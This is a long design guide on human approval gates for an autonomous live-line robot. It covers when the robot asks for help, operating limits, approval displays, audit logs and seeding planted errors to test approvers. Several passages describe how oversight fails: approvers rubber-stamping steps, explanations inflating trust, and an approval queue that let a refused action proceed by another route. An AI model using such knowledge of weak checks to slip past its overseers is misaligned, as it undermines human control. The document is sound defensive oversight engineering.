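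One version of the robot planned its own actions. After each action it beeped, listed what it could do next and highlighted its choice. If the volunteer did nothing for 10 seconds, the robot carried out that choice. The other version listed the possible actions but had no plan, so it waited for the volunteer to pick one.

Teams with the planning robot reported more rooms. The robot's fan-out was 2.30, against 1.66 for the robot that waited, which means it needed about 43% of a volunteer's time instead of 60%. But the experiment compared a robot that had a plan with one that didn't, so it can't show that a veto works better than approval. Testing this would require another robot that proposes its planned action and waits for a yes.

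The volunteers let more actions go ahead in silence as the session went on, and stepped in more often again only near the end. This did little harm because the robot planned accurately. The researchers left the study of robots that plan badly for later work. With such a robot, the same habit would let errors through. Silence also leaves no record of whether the person agreed, was busy with a puzzle or had left the room.

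The study found no significant difference in situation awareness and gives a p-value of 0.67, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference that large 67% of the time. However, the reported test statistic, F(1, 17) = 3.50, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.08. That is close to the usual limit of 0.05, and the study had only 19 people, so the result is weak evidence that a veto leaves awareness intact.

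A veto saves attention but not necessarily time, since waiting 10 seconds for a possible veto takes as long as waiting 10 seconds for approval. It suits steps that the robot can reverse and that do little harm if wrong, such as moving the camera.

### How a robot can tell when to ask

Asking when unsure works best when most steps are routine, a few are ambiguous, and the robot can tell which are which. The designer has to decide how unsure the robot must be before it asks. An AI model that assigns 80% confidence to an answer may be right much less than 80% of the time, so a limit picked by intuition could be badly wrong. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, sets the limit using past cases with known answers.

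Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied it to robots that plan with a language model. Their method, KnowNo, has four steps:

1. The language model writes four possible next actions, and the software adds a fifth option for anything not listed.
2. The model gives each option a confidence between 0 and 1.
3. The software keeps every option whose confidence reaches the limit.
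4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

To set the limit, engineers collect cases that resemble the robot's future work and mark the correct option in each. A case's score is one minus the model's confidence in the correct option, so a high score means that the model did badly. With $N$ cases and an error target $\epsilon$, the engineers sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position

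$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$$

With 99 cases and an error target of 10%, $k = 100 \times 0.9 = 90$, so they take the 90th smallest score. Suppose that this score is 0.8. The robot then keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.8 = 0.2:

| Confidence in the upper wire | Confidence in the lower wire | Options the software keeps | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.30 | Both wires | Asks a person |
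| 0.85 | 0.10 | Upper wire | Goes to the upper wire |

The method works because a new case from the same source, when ranked with the 99 old ones, is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It therefore has a 90% chance of landing in the first 90, and whenever it does, the correct option is among those the software keeps.

If the lower wire is the right one in the second row of the table, the robot confidently goes to the wrong wire without asking. The 10% target allows for such errors. If they were more common among the calibration cases, the 90th score would be higher, perhaps 0.95. The limit would then fall to 0.05, and the robot would ask about both rows. Calibration therefore makes an overconfident robot ask more often, but it can't detect when the robot is about to make a confident mistake.

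For a job with several steps, Ren and colleagues score the whole job by the step where the model had the least confidence in the correct action, so the error target applies to the whole job. If each of twelve independent steps had its own 10% error target instead, the chance of a job without errors could be as low as $0.9^{12}$, or 28%.

### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the calibration cases. Engineers who calibrate a robot on clean wires in summer can't rely on the same limit when the wires are covered in ice. The 90% is also an average over possible sets of calibration cases. With 99 cases, the true rate for a particular set typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. Ren and colleagues allowed for this by using 400 cases and a stricter limit. Labelling the cases took 1.5 to 4 hours.

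The person must also answer correctly. If a robot asks for help in half of its jobs and the person picks the wrong option in a fifth of those, up to another 10% of jobs would fail, which could double the engineers' target error rate. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) points out that earlier work concentrated on when robots should ask and neglected how people's knowledge of the scene or the robot's interface affects how well they answer.

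The method also assumes that the robot has described the scene correctly and can carry out the chosen action. In a kitchen experiment with a target of 85%, KnowNo's plans were right 87% of the time, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks.

A robot that asks only when unsure may not ask much less often than one that needs approval for every step. In another experiment, researchers gave the planner only part of a simulated person's preferences for how an arm should sort toy food. With help, the arm completed 74% of the tasks, close to the 75% target, compared with 38% without help. But it asked for help at 58% of the steps and in 92% of the trials.

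Rare errors are another problem for power-line work. The robot in the earlier cost example gets one in 500 critical steps wrong, so it would meet a 10% error target without ever asking. To set a target of 0.1%, the engineers would need at least 999 calibration cases, because with fewer, the formula gives a position past the end of the list of scores.

### Newer ways of asking

The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes KnowNo's successors, some of which distinguish ambiguous instructions from difficult tasks. This matters because asking a person which of two wires to use doesn't help if the robot's arm can't reach either.

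*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a robot arm that chooses between acting and asking a person for help. The software samples ten possible movements, predicts the outcome of each and describes it in words. An AI model then compares these descriptions with the person's instruction and has "none of the above" as an extra option. If one movement remains after calibration, the arm carries it out. If several options remain, the robot asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to correct the movement by hand, and the software learns from the correction.

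In a task of putting a cup in one of two bins, choosing among movements without calibration raised the success rate by 45 percentage points when the instructions were clear, but by only 15 when they were ambiguous. Adding calibration and questions raised it by about another 15 points when the instructions were ambiguous. With the new method, people intervened during 6% of the task, compared with 10% when a person watched and took over at will. On a harder task, inserting a table leg, the figures were closer, at 5% and 6%. These comparisons somewhat favour the new method, because the researchers counted each question as a single step of the arm's movement, and answering may take much longer.

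Training can also reduce the number of questions. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) started with a small language model that was confidently wrong so often that calibration made it ask at every step. After ordinary training on tasks in a simulated grid world, it asked at 12.7% of steps with a 95% success target. Training that also penalised the model for keeping extra options reduced this to 9.7%. In both cases, 98.7% of missions were correct.

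The choice of success target affected how often the robot asked questions more than the new training method did. The same trained model asked at 1.0% of steps with an 85% target and at 13.3% with a 96% target. A designer can therefore make a robot look more independent by accepting more errors, so a buyer should ask for the success target along with the rate of questions.

*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) describes software that learns from the robot's progress and past interventions whether help is likely to be useful, given the operator's expertise. This could spare an operator questions they can't answer any better than the robot.

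*InteLiPlan* (Ly, Lu and Havoutis, 2024) describes a household robot that checks each action before executing it. The robot asks for guidance if it can't find an object, can't reach it or sees more than one that matches the request. It succeeded in 95% of object-fetching tasks, including some where it had to recover from a failure. An operator can easily understand why this robot is asking. But it would not ask about the wrong wire if its camera could see the wire, its arm could reach it and its software recognised only one match.

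### Operating limits with no gate

To enforce operating limits, *Safe-SDL* recommends a method called a control barrier function. Engineers define a quantity $h$ that is positive while the robot is safe and reaches zero at the edge of the safe region. The controller then limits how fast $h$ can shrink:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \geq -\gamma h$$

The constant $\gamma$ determines how early the robot slows down. If a movement would break the rule, the controller replaces it with the closest one that doesn't, and leaves all other movements unchanged.

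For example, the Chinese draft sets a 10 cm clearance from a neighbouring live wire. If $h$ is the distance to that wire minus 10 cm and $\gamma$ is 1 per second, the arm may approach at the draft's top speed of 20 cm per second only while it is at least 30 cm away. At 15 cm, it must slow to 5 cm per second, and at 10 cm it must stop approaching. If the wind pushes the wire towards the arm, the arm has to back away, so this method needs accurate tracking and enough room to retreat.

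Operating limits suit fast hazards and routine steps where errors have minor consequences, but they won't stop the robot from connecting the wrong customer's lead. A designer can also prohibit certain actions. For example, Claude Code's automatic check never approves sending secrets to an outside service, so users must leave the automatic mode or run the command themselves to do that. A designer could similarly prevent a power-line robot from cutting a conductor unless a person steers the tool.

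### Automatic checks before the person sees the plan

An automatic plan check can correct some mistakes before an operator reviews the plan. *VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) describes one for household robots. A language model first translates the task into logical statements about what must happen. It then checks each action in the plan alongside its neighbours and keeps, moves or removes it, or adds a missing step before it. In a plan for making tea, it would remove a repeated "pour tea" step and add a missing step for putting in the tea bag.

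The researchers compared the plans with reference plans for the same tasks. These are the average numbers of errors per plan:

| Type of error | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Actions in the wrong place | 16.5 | 9.5 |
| Unnecessary actions | 9.1 | 8.3 |
| Missing actions | 10.3 | 10.2 |

The check greatly improved the order but found almost none of the missing actions. Three simpler checks made the order worse. The plans came from small language models that are weak by today's standards, so the absolute numbers are a poor guide to current robots. The count of misplaced actions also overstates ordering errors, since one omission near the start shifts every later action out of position.

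Step approval doesn't reveal missing actions either, so a designer shouldn't assume that the person and the check will each catch what the other misses. For a job as standard as the lead connection, a fixed list of required steps would be a better safeguard. A simple program can refuse any plan that strips the wire without testing it for voltage. The operator can then focus on what the list doesn't cover, such as whether the plan names the right wire.

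### Changing the arrangement during the job

A designer can use more than one arrangement in the same job. *MOSAIC* (Oberacker, Richter and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets one operator adjust how much each robot in a team decides. At the mission level, the robots choose their own objectives, such as a rock to examine. At the task level, the operator can send a robot to a particular place or disable some of its actions. At the driver level, the operator steers the robot.

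The researchers tested the system in a Swiss quarry that simulated the surface of the moon. Water damage disabled one of their five robots before the final 40-minute mission. That robot was supposed to propose rocks for the operator to accept or reject, so the mission didn't test this form of approval gate, and the operator had to mark the targets by hand.

The four remaining robots succeeded in 14 of 17 measurements. They kept the operator busy for 78% of the mission, with 31% spent on steering, 27% on monitoring and 20% on troubleshooting. The robots worked without steering or troubleshooting 86% of the time, and from that figure the fan-out formula gives an estimate of about seven robots per person. The 86% excludes monitoring, so a buyer who used it to plan staffing would hire too few people.

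The robots also needed very different amounts of help. The operator steered one for 0.1% of the mission and another, which had software and network trouble, for 17%. This is a good reason to adjust each robot separately. But an operator steering one robot can't pay much attention to the others, and Oberacker and colleagues recommend a second person for steering and an automatic queue that prioritizes requests.

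Software can also adjust the level of approval. Claude Code returns to manual approval if its automatic check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. A power-line robot could switch to step approval after three failed attempts to grip a wire. But the approver then joins at the hardest point of the job and may not have followed the earlier steps. The robot should therefore reach a safe state before switching and show the recent failures with its first request.

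### Which option suits which step

The examples come mainly from the lead connection. A step that fits more than one row may need more than one option.

| Type of step | Example | Suitable option |
|---|---|---|
| Any step of a job that is new to the robot | The first few lead connections | Step approval |
| Permanent, with an error that a person can see beforehand | Stripping the insulation | A gate before that step |
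| Unsafe to interrupt once it has begun | Placing and tightening the clamp | One gate before both actions, with a torque limit |
| Part of a sequence that a person can judge in advance | Removing parts from a battery | Plan approval after an automatic check |
| Dependent on something that appears during the job | Cleaning metal that may be corroded | A new approval if the scene no longer matches the plan |
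| Usually clear but sometimes ambiguous, with a tolerable cost of error | Choosing which of two similar tools to pick up | Asking when unsure |
| Reversible, with a person already watching | Moving the camera to a new viewpoint | Veto |
| Routine and cheap to repeat | Changing the tool | Operating limits with no gate |
| Exposed to a hazard that develops faster than a person can react | Moving the arm near a neighbouring live wire | Operating limits, plus a gate if the target could be wrong |

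## Design the approval so that it is a real check

A gate before the right step still achieves little if the approver sees only a green marker and an "OK" button. The person must be able to tell a wrong step from a right one, and the robot must then do exactly what the person approved. A request for approval can pass through six stages:

1. The planning software proposes a step.
2. Automatic checks reject the step or let it through.
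3. The arm's controller loads the step and reports back what it has loaded.
4. The approver answers "yes", "no" or "can't tell".
5. The controller checks the scene again and moves the arm.
6. The robot reports the result, and the system stores a record.

### Check what a machine can check first

The proposal should name one action, one target and the limits on the movement. An operator can judge "place the clamp on the second wire from the top and tighten it to 20 newton-metres", but not "continue with connection".

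Next, the software needs a rule for which proposals go to a person. *InfraMind* (2025) describes an AI agent that operates industrial management software. Before pressing a button, the agent checks whether it is on a list of critical buttons. If it is, the operator must approve the action, reject it, or take over. But if a critical button is missing from the list, the agent can press it without approval. A robot's designer can avoid this by instead listing the actions that need no approval and having the robot stop for approval before any other.

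The automatic checks should also test whether the robot's information about its surroundings is good enough for the action. *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, a literature review by Barak Or (2026), head of the company STATE16, gives the example of a warehouse robot that is moving at 1.2 metres per second and needs 0.95 metres to stop, including a safety margin. If a pallet obstructs its view so that it can rely on only 0.8 metres of clear floor, the system should block the movement, even if the planning software reports high confidence. An ordinary controller might accept the command because it treats an outdated map as correct.

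A cautious check assumes the worst position that the sensors can't rule out:

$$\max_{s \in U} c(a, s) \leq 0$$

Here $a$ is the proposed movement, $U$ contains every position the wire could be in, and $c$ measures how far the movement would exceed a limit. Suppose the bare section of wire is 2.4 cm longer than the clamp, leaving 1.2 cm at each end. If the cameras locate the wire to within 0.5 cm, the worst case is 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7 cm, so the clamp fits. If a blurred image raises the error to 1.5 cm, the worst case is +0.3 cm, and the clamp could land on the insulation. The robot should then take another picture before it asks anyone to approve the movement.

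### What the approver must see

The approver needs to see where the arm will go. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a preview that shows a transparent robot making the next movement. An arm can appear blue if it can reach the position and red if it can't or barely can. Operators can look for collisions before the real robot moves.

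A blue arm shows only that the movement is possible, and the arm would also be blue if it were moving to the wrong wire. A 3D model, like the one on the bolting robot's screen, shows the software's estimate of where things are, so an error in locating the wire may not be visible in it. The display should therefore draw the path on a current camera image that is wide enough to include the neighbouring wires, and show how old the image is.

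The approver also needs to see the evidence for the choice of target. For the lead connection, this could be a photograph of the tag on the lead beside the matching line of the work order, and a second view showing the wire running back to the pole.

Finally, the screen should show what could go wrong and what the machine has not checked, such as "the software cannot confirm that this lead belongs to this customer", so that the approver knows where to look. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) analysed the hazards of a two-armed robot that holds patients in position for breast X-rays. One error they foresaw was a radiographer approving a planned movement without reviewing its safety margins. They require the display to indicate when an automatic decision is provisional or unstable. This was a design study, so it doesn't show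 how well these measures work.

### Why explanations can make approvers worse

It seems natural to show the robot's reasons as well. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested explanations with 308 people who answered factual questions with help from an AI assistant. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong on their own and made some of the assistant's answers wrong. Each question had two possible answers, so anyone who disagreed with the assistant had in effect rejected its answer:

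| What people saw | Wrong answers they rejected | Correct answers they rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 21.8% | 32.8% |
| An explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% |
| Links to sources | 31.8% | 26.6% |
| An explanation and links | 23.1% | 20.1% |

Explanations made people agree with the assistant more often, whether it was right or wrong. Links to sources helped them reject more wrong answers and fewer correct ones. Adding an explanation to the links removed most of the improvement in catching errors.

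Answering trivia questions is very different from working on live wires, and a trained operator knows more about the job than these people knew about their questions. But *Waypoint* (2026), a paper on planning with coding agents, cites other studies in which explanations made people more likely to accept advice, whether or not it was correct. According to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), people tend to treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence instead of judging what it says.

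People opened a link only about a quarter of the time, so a robot's screen should show the photograph of the tag from the start. Evidence also takes time to read. When the assistant was wrong, people who had links spent about 30 seconds longer on the question, which would add $3 to a pause at the $360 an hour used in the earlier cost example.

People did better when the explanation for a wrong answer contradicted it. For example, one wrong answer claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. A robot should likewise give figures that an operator can compare, such as the lengths of the clamp and the bare wire, instead of a fluent sentence about why the spot is suitable.

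Designers can't judge whether a display works by how much users trust it. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 248 people used an AI assistant for tasks such as booking flights and paying bills, and their trust in a plan matched its quality only half the time. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) found that users' average trust rose from 3.6 out of 7 for AI models in general before the task to 5.5 during it. Yet they checked less in the second half of the session and accepted results that looked plausible.

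### The three-part display for rescue drones

One way to keep explanations from dominating the screen is to hide them until the operator wants them. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue*, did this for a system in which a language model plans missions for three drones. The operator sees:

- a short summary of the plan in plain language
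- the model's reasoning, if the operator asks for it
- the program code that the drones will run.

The drones start only after the operator confirms the plan. The code matters because a summary can be right while the code does something else.

Ten operators tried the system in simulated disaster areas. Missions succeeded 94% of the time when operators reviewed and corrected the plans, and 62% of the time when the drones carried out the first plan without review. If the first plans would have failed 38% of the time in both versions, review prevented 32 of every 38 failures, or about 84%. The average mission took 463 seconds with review and 387 without.

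These results support having a person review the plans, but the study did not test the display separately. The 84% is also a poor guide to how often reviewers would catch bad plans from a working robot, because more than a third of the first plans failed and the operators had information that the planner lacked, such as a weather alert. The effect on workload is unclear because review increased it according to the text, but the results table shows a lower score with review.

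Few live-line workers could check program code, so the third part should show them the commands in physical terms: the wire the controller is tracking, the point where the clamp will land and the torque limit. These values must come from the controller that moves the arm, since a summary written by the planning software could repeat that software's mistake.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* also recommends making users verify a recommendation actively, for example by asking them why it might be wrong. A power-line display could ask the operator to tap the wire named in the work order before it reveals the robot's choice. If the two choices differ, the robot stops. This takes longer than pressing "yes", so it probably should be used only for the most dangerous steps, and operators could also start tapping out of habit, without checking.

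### Select before operate

Power grids already have a safeguard against sending a command to the wrong device. IEC 61850, the international standard for communication in substations, calls it "select before operate". An ABB manual on ManualsLib gives it as the normal setting for circuit breakers, disconnectors and grounding switches. Another ABB manual on ManualsLib shows the messages for closing a breaker, which work roughly like this:

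1. The operator selects a breaker and the position it should move to.
2. The breaker's controller reserves it and reports back that it is selected.
3. The operator sees which breaker has answered and sends a second command to operate it.
4. The controller accepts the command, closes the breaker and reports each change of position with the time.
5. The controller sends a message that ends the command and releases the breaker.

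While the breaker is selected, only the computer that selected it can operate it, according to Schneider Electric's *Controls with Enhanced Security*. Direct control skips the selection, so several computers could send conflicting commands at once (WinCC OA's *IEC 61850 Control Model*). The final message tells the operator whether the operation succeeded (Schneider Electric's *Control Models*).

A power-line robot can use this sequence without making the operator approve everything twice. The planning software sends the proposed step to the arm's controller, which reserves the arm and reports back the target it has loaded. The screen shows the operator that target. The operator's "yes" is then the second command, and the controller accepts it only for the step it has reserved.

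This protects against a mix-up between the planner and the arm, and against two operators commanding the same robot. It doesn't protect against a misread work order, because a grid operator who selects the wrong breaker will see that breaker's name come back and may well confirm it. The sequence also doesn't prove who sent a command, so a robot needs separate protection against forged approvals. The standard calls the version with the final message "control with enhanced security", but NettedAutomation's *What is “Control with Enhanced Security”?* (2015) explains that the term has nothing to do with cyber security.

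### Let each approval expire

Each approval should cover one attempt at one step, and only while the scene stays the same. If the clamp slips off, the robot needs a new approval before it tries again, because the first attempt may have bent the wire or moved the lead.

Each request should also have a number, and the operator's answer to the controller should include that number. Otherwise, an operator could press "yes" just as a new request replaces the old one, and approve something they haven't read.

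Grid controllers already limit the time between selecting a breaker and operating it. A GE relay manual on ManualsLib lists a range of 2 to 60 seconds for this limit, with a default of 30 seconds. A robot needs one limit on how old the image may be when the operator answers, and another on how long the robot may wait after the answer before it moves. The second limit can be very short, perhaps two seconds, if the arm is already in position.

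The first limit is harder to choose because if it is too long, the operator approves a step based on an outdated image, and if it is too short, it adds the time pressure that made pilots miss more conflicts. When the limit passes, the robot should refresh the image and mark what has changed, without counting the delay as a refusal.

Just before moving, the controller should confirm that the wire and the lead are still the approved ones and that nothing has entered the arm's path. For the mammography robot, Stefanakos and colleagues require that the patient's posture and readiness and the planned path be checked again after any interruption or unexpected movement. They also require a minimum time for the scene to settle. A power-line robot could wait until the wire has stopped swinging after a gust.

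### When no answer comes or permission is withdrawn

If nobody answers a request for several minutes, the robot should stop waiting beside the line and move its arms away from it.

The right response is less obvious once the robot has started. Xie and colleagues' power-line robot locks its arm when it loses contact with the ground station, which makes sense when a person is steering. But if an autonomous robot did this halfway through tightening a clamp, it would leave the clamp loose on a live wire until contact returned. Finishing the last few turns would probably be safer.

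An operator may also withdraw permission, for instance because the control room has called off the job. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) distinguishes this from a fault or a hazard, because a safe action can still lose permission. Stopping midway can create a new danger, so the article advises engineers to define approved ways out of an action in advance. Existing procedures may already define some of these, but the engineers need to check that every stage of the action is covered.

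For the clamp, the ways out could look like this:

| Event | Clamp not yet on the wire | Clamp on the wire but loose | Clamp tight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost link | Hold the clamp clear of the wire | Finish tightening, then hold still | Hold still |
| Permission withdrawn | Move the clamp away | Follow the way out chosen for that reason | Leave the joint and withdraw |
| Emergency stop | Stop at once | Stop at once | Stop at once |

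The middle cell depends on why the operator withdrew permission. If the job is over for the day, the robot should finish the joint. If the clamp is on the wrong wire, tightening it makes the mistake harder to undo, but pulling it off could cause an electric arc if current is already flowing. The utility's live-line engineers should decide before the job what the robot will do, since an operator can't work it out in two seconds. The emergency stop remains immediate because somebody may be in the arm's path.

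No single fallback is safe for every robot. Stefanakos and colleagues want the mammography robot to go into a soft, low-force posture after a fault, before anyone steps in to help the patient. But a robot arm working on a power line could drop a wire or a tool if it did the same.

Engineers can test the robot's planned exits by withdrawing permission at random points and comparing what the robot does with the plan, as Gill-Lakhowal recommends. They should begin on a de-energized power line.

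### What the robot does after a refusal

A person who refuses a step should tell the robot what to change. The assistant in *Plan-Then-Execute* gives users three buttons at each step: "Proceed", "Feedback" (which leads to a new proposal) and "Specify Action" (which lets the user choose the action). In the drone system of Ji and colleagues, the operator's correction, such as avoiding the north-west quadrant, becomes a high-priority constraint on the next plan. The system replanned successfully in 97% of the cases that operators flagged.

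Typing is awkward beside a power line, so the screen could offer a few reasons for refusing a step, such as "wrong wire", "wrong lead" or "damaged metal". The software should show how it has interpreted the reason. It must not repeat the same proposal unless something has changed, because an operator who is tired of repeated requests may eventually approve it. After two refusals of the same step, the crew should take over or stop the job.

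The operator should have a separate "Can't tell" button. An operator whose view is blocked has no reason to call the step wrong, but shouldn't have to approve it either. The robot can respond with a picture from another angle.

When a user specifies an action, the *Plan-Then-Execute* assistant carries it out without further review. A robot should apply the same automatic checks to the operator's commands as to the planner's, because operators also make mistakes, as they did at the DARPA Robotics Challenge.

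### Who approves, and when two people should

The approver should be qualified to do the step by hand and trained to take over the robot by remote control. On a live line, the approver should know what a sound joint looks like and what the robot's sensors can miss. A technician who knows only the software may approve a correctly placed clamp without noticing that the metal under it is corroded.

Everyone must know at any moment who is responsible for approving the robot's steps. One criterion for industrial robots in *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026) is that only one authorised operator is in control at a time. In substations, a similar arrangement called control authority determines who may send commands and from where. Corna and Oliveira write in *Benefits of Implementing Control Authority in Substation Automation Systems* that the system can also track where each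 command came from and whether it was valid. When a shift changes, the new operator should explicitly take control, and any pending approval request should start again.

Stefanakos and colleagues require confirmation in several steps or from several sources before the mammography robot starts a dangerous movement. Two clicks by the same person are the weakest version, because the person soon makes both clicks as a single action. A second source could be a sensor or another person.

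When a wrong step could kill someone, having a second person check it from a different vantage point is worth the delay. The operator on the ground could approve the position shown on the screen while a colleague near the line reads the tag on the lead. Each should answer before seeing the other's answer, so that neither simply agrees with the other.

Requiring two approvals also produces more false rejections. If each person independently refuses 2% of correct steps, together they refuse

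$$1 - 0.98^2 = 0.0396$$

or about 4%. The robot also has to wait for the slower of the two. Whether the law requires a second person is a separate question.

### One clamp request from start to finish

The robot is about to connect customer lead 14A. Its request covers both placing the clamp and tightening it. The figures are illustrative.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The planning software proposes to clamp the lead to the second wire and tighten it to 20 newton-metres. |
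| 1 s | The automatic checks pass. The clamp fits the bare section, and the neighbouring wire is 14 cm away. |
| 2 s | The controller reserves the arm and reports back its target. The screen shows the path on a current image, with a photograph of the lead's tag beside the work order. |
| 10 s | The operator notices that the tag reads 14B and refuses, choosing "wrong lead". |
| 11 s | The controller releases the step. The robot puts the lead back, with the clamp clear of the wire throughout. |
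| 80 s | The robot has picked up another lead and sends a new request, with a new number and new pictures. |
| 92 s | The operator reads the tag, checks the wire and approves. |
| 93 s | A gust has moved the wire by 3 cm. The controller confirms that it is still tracking the same wire, corrects the path and starts. |
| 98 s | The clamp is on the wire, and tightening begins. |
| 101 s | The radio link drops. The robot finishes tightening, as the engineers decided in advance. |
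| 106 s | The torque reaches 20 newton-metres, and the arm holds still. |
| 115 s | The link returns. The robot sends the torque reading and a picture, and the operator inspects the joint. |

The operator caught the error because the screen showed the tag. If the tags had bar codes, a scanner could have rejected lead 14B before the operator saw the request, so the utility should probably add bar codes.

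### What to record

The record should let an investigator reconstruct what the robot proposed, what the approver saw and what happened next. Or's review proposes nine fields for each decision. For the second clamp request, they could contain:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What the sensors observed | Camera images and laser scan, with their times |
| Proposed action | Clamp lead 14A to the second wire and tighten to 20 newton-metres |
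| Estimated state of the scene | Positions of the wires, the arm and the clamp |
| Evidence that the estimate was reliable | Wire located to within 0.5 cm, all sensors working |
| Limits in force | 10 cm clearance, maximum torque |
| Decision | Approved |
| Fallback | Finish tightening if the link drops, used at 101 s |
| Timing | Request at 80 s, approval at 92 s, movement at 93 s |
| Audit trail | Software versions and reason codes |

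This list was designed for automatic decisions as well, so it includes little about the approver. The utility should also record who answered, which control terminal they used and exactly what the screen showed. Without the screen image, an investigator can't tell whether the operator overlooked the wrong tag or never had a chance to see it.

Gill-Lakhowal recommends documenting how quickly a withdrawal of permission reaches the machinery, who approved the way out, and what permission the robot had throughout the action. The speed matters because a refusal that arrives after the clamp has touched the wire is too late to prevent the connection.

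The system should record every approval and refusal, including those for steps that went well. If the utility records only incidents, it can't tell whether an operator who approved a wrong step in two seconds was unusually careless that day or always answers that fast.

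## Test the approvers and decide when to remove or restore a gate

An operator who approves a good robot's steps may go for weeks without seeing a wrong one, so a utility needs to plant errors to measure how many the operator catches. It also needs to count the robot's own errors before deciding whether a gate is still worth keeping.

### False images in baggage screening

Airports have long used seeded errors. Their software adds false images of bombs, guns and knives to the X-rays of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and immediately learns whether the item was false. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without it.

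In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million such tests of 728 screeners at one European airport. They compared the scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the screeners. The screeners found 79% of these items, and those who did better on the false images also did better in the covert tests. When a screener's score was one standard deviation higher, the odds of finding the real item were almost 50% higher, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%.

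However, screeners caught a larger share of the false items than of the real ones. A utility should therefore rely on seeded errors more to compare teams, displays or times of day than to measure the exact share of real errors its operators catch.

### How to plant a wrong step

The planted steps should be ones the robot could really propose, such as clamping the neighbouring customer's lead or placing the clamp partly on the insulation. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) suggests replaying near misses as well as inventing failures. Reviewers first work out the right answer to a replayed case with plenty of time, and the organisation then checks whether its staff reach the same answer under a normal workload.

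Some planted steps should do more than the job requires, because pilots were worst at noticing that kind of error. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), which draws lessons from security incidents with AI agents, recommends including proposals whose scope is ambiguous. The earlier cleaning request that also loosens an old clamp would be a good test.

The mix of easy and hard errors in a test can greatly change the catch rate. In the covert tests at the airport, the odds of finding an item in the most complex cases were about an eighth of those in the simplest. A utility that plants only obvious errors will overestimate how many errors its approvers catch, so it should report the results for each type of error separately.

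The pictures also have to look real. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) found visible flaws in about one false image in six, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. It estimated that screeners would have missed 12.8% of the threats instead of 11.7% if no items had been badly aligned. The effect could be larger on a power line, where an operator would immediately notice a sunny photograph on a rainy day.

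### Make sure a planted step can't run

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a test becomes an incident if its result can change the live system. On a robot, the arm's controller should block the test step. If the operator approves an error planted as a test, the controller should find no step reserved under that request's number, so the arm stays still.

After the operator answers a test request, the screen should reveal the test and then show the real request for a separate decision. If the test changed only what the operator saw, as in Anthropic's trial, and the robot's original step were still waiting, a "yes" would start a movement the operator had never seen. Operators also need a reminder to check the real request properly, because Buser and colleagues note that screeners may wrongly assume a bag is safe once they learn that it contains no false item.

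Engineers should first test the gate itself on a de-energized line. They should refuse a step, cancel one, edit one and let one time out, checking that the arm stays still each time and that the edited step needs a new approval. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a similar audit, which an approval queue failed. A system can record a refusal and still let the action go ahead by another route.

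The utility should not plant errors while the robot holds a load or a loose clamp, or during an emergency. It also needs a plan for when an operator responds to a planted error by pressing the emergency stop or calling the control room.

### When to test, and what to tell staff

Tests should happen at random times in the early, middle and late parts of the shift. Anthropic's testers caught fewer errors late in their sessions, and attention can fade much sooner. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss aviation security research centre, cites a study in which screeners' performance dropped after ten minutes when the workload was high.

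Operators should know that they will be tested, what the tests measure and who sees the results, but not when a test will come. *Blind testing in firearms*, a paper on forensic examiners, explains that people may behave differently when they recognise a test, which can inflate their accuracy on it. The forensic laboratory in Houston therefore mixes invented cases into the normal work of six sections, including toxicology and fingerprints (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019, *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*). The laboratory still runs the announced tests that its accreditation requires.

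Secret testing can damage trust. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends planting errors but warns that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could reuse the data to judge performance. It suggests that a missed error should lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. A utility should agree on these uses of the results with its staff before the first test.

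### What 30 catches out of 40 can prove

Suppose operators catch 30 of 40 seeded errors. Their estimated catch rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 59% to 87%. They would be very unlikely to catch as many as 30 if their true rate were below 59%, or as few as 30 if it were above 87%. Catching 120 of 160 would narrow the interval to about 68% to 81%.

Forty tests are too few to show whether operators' attention fades over a shift. If they catch 17 of 20 early in the shift and 13 of 20 late, the difference could easily be due to chance.

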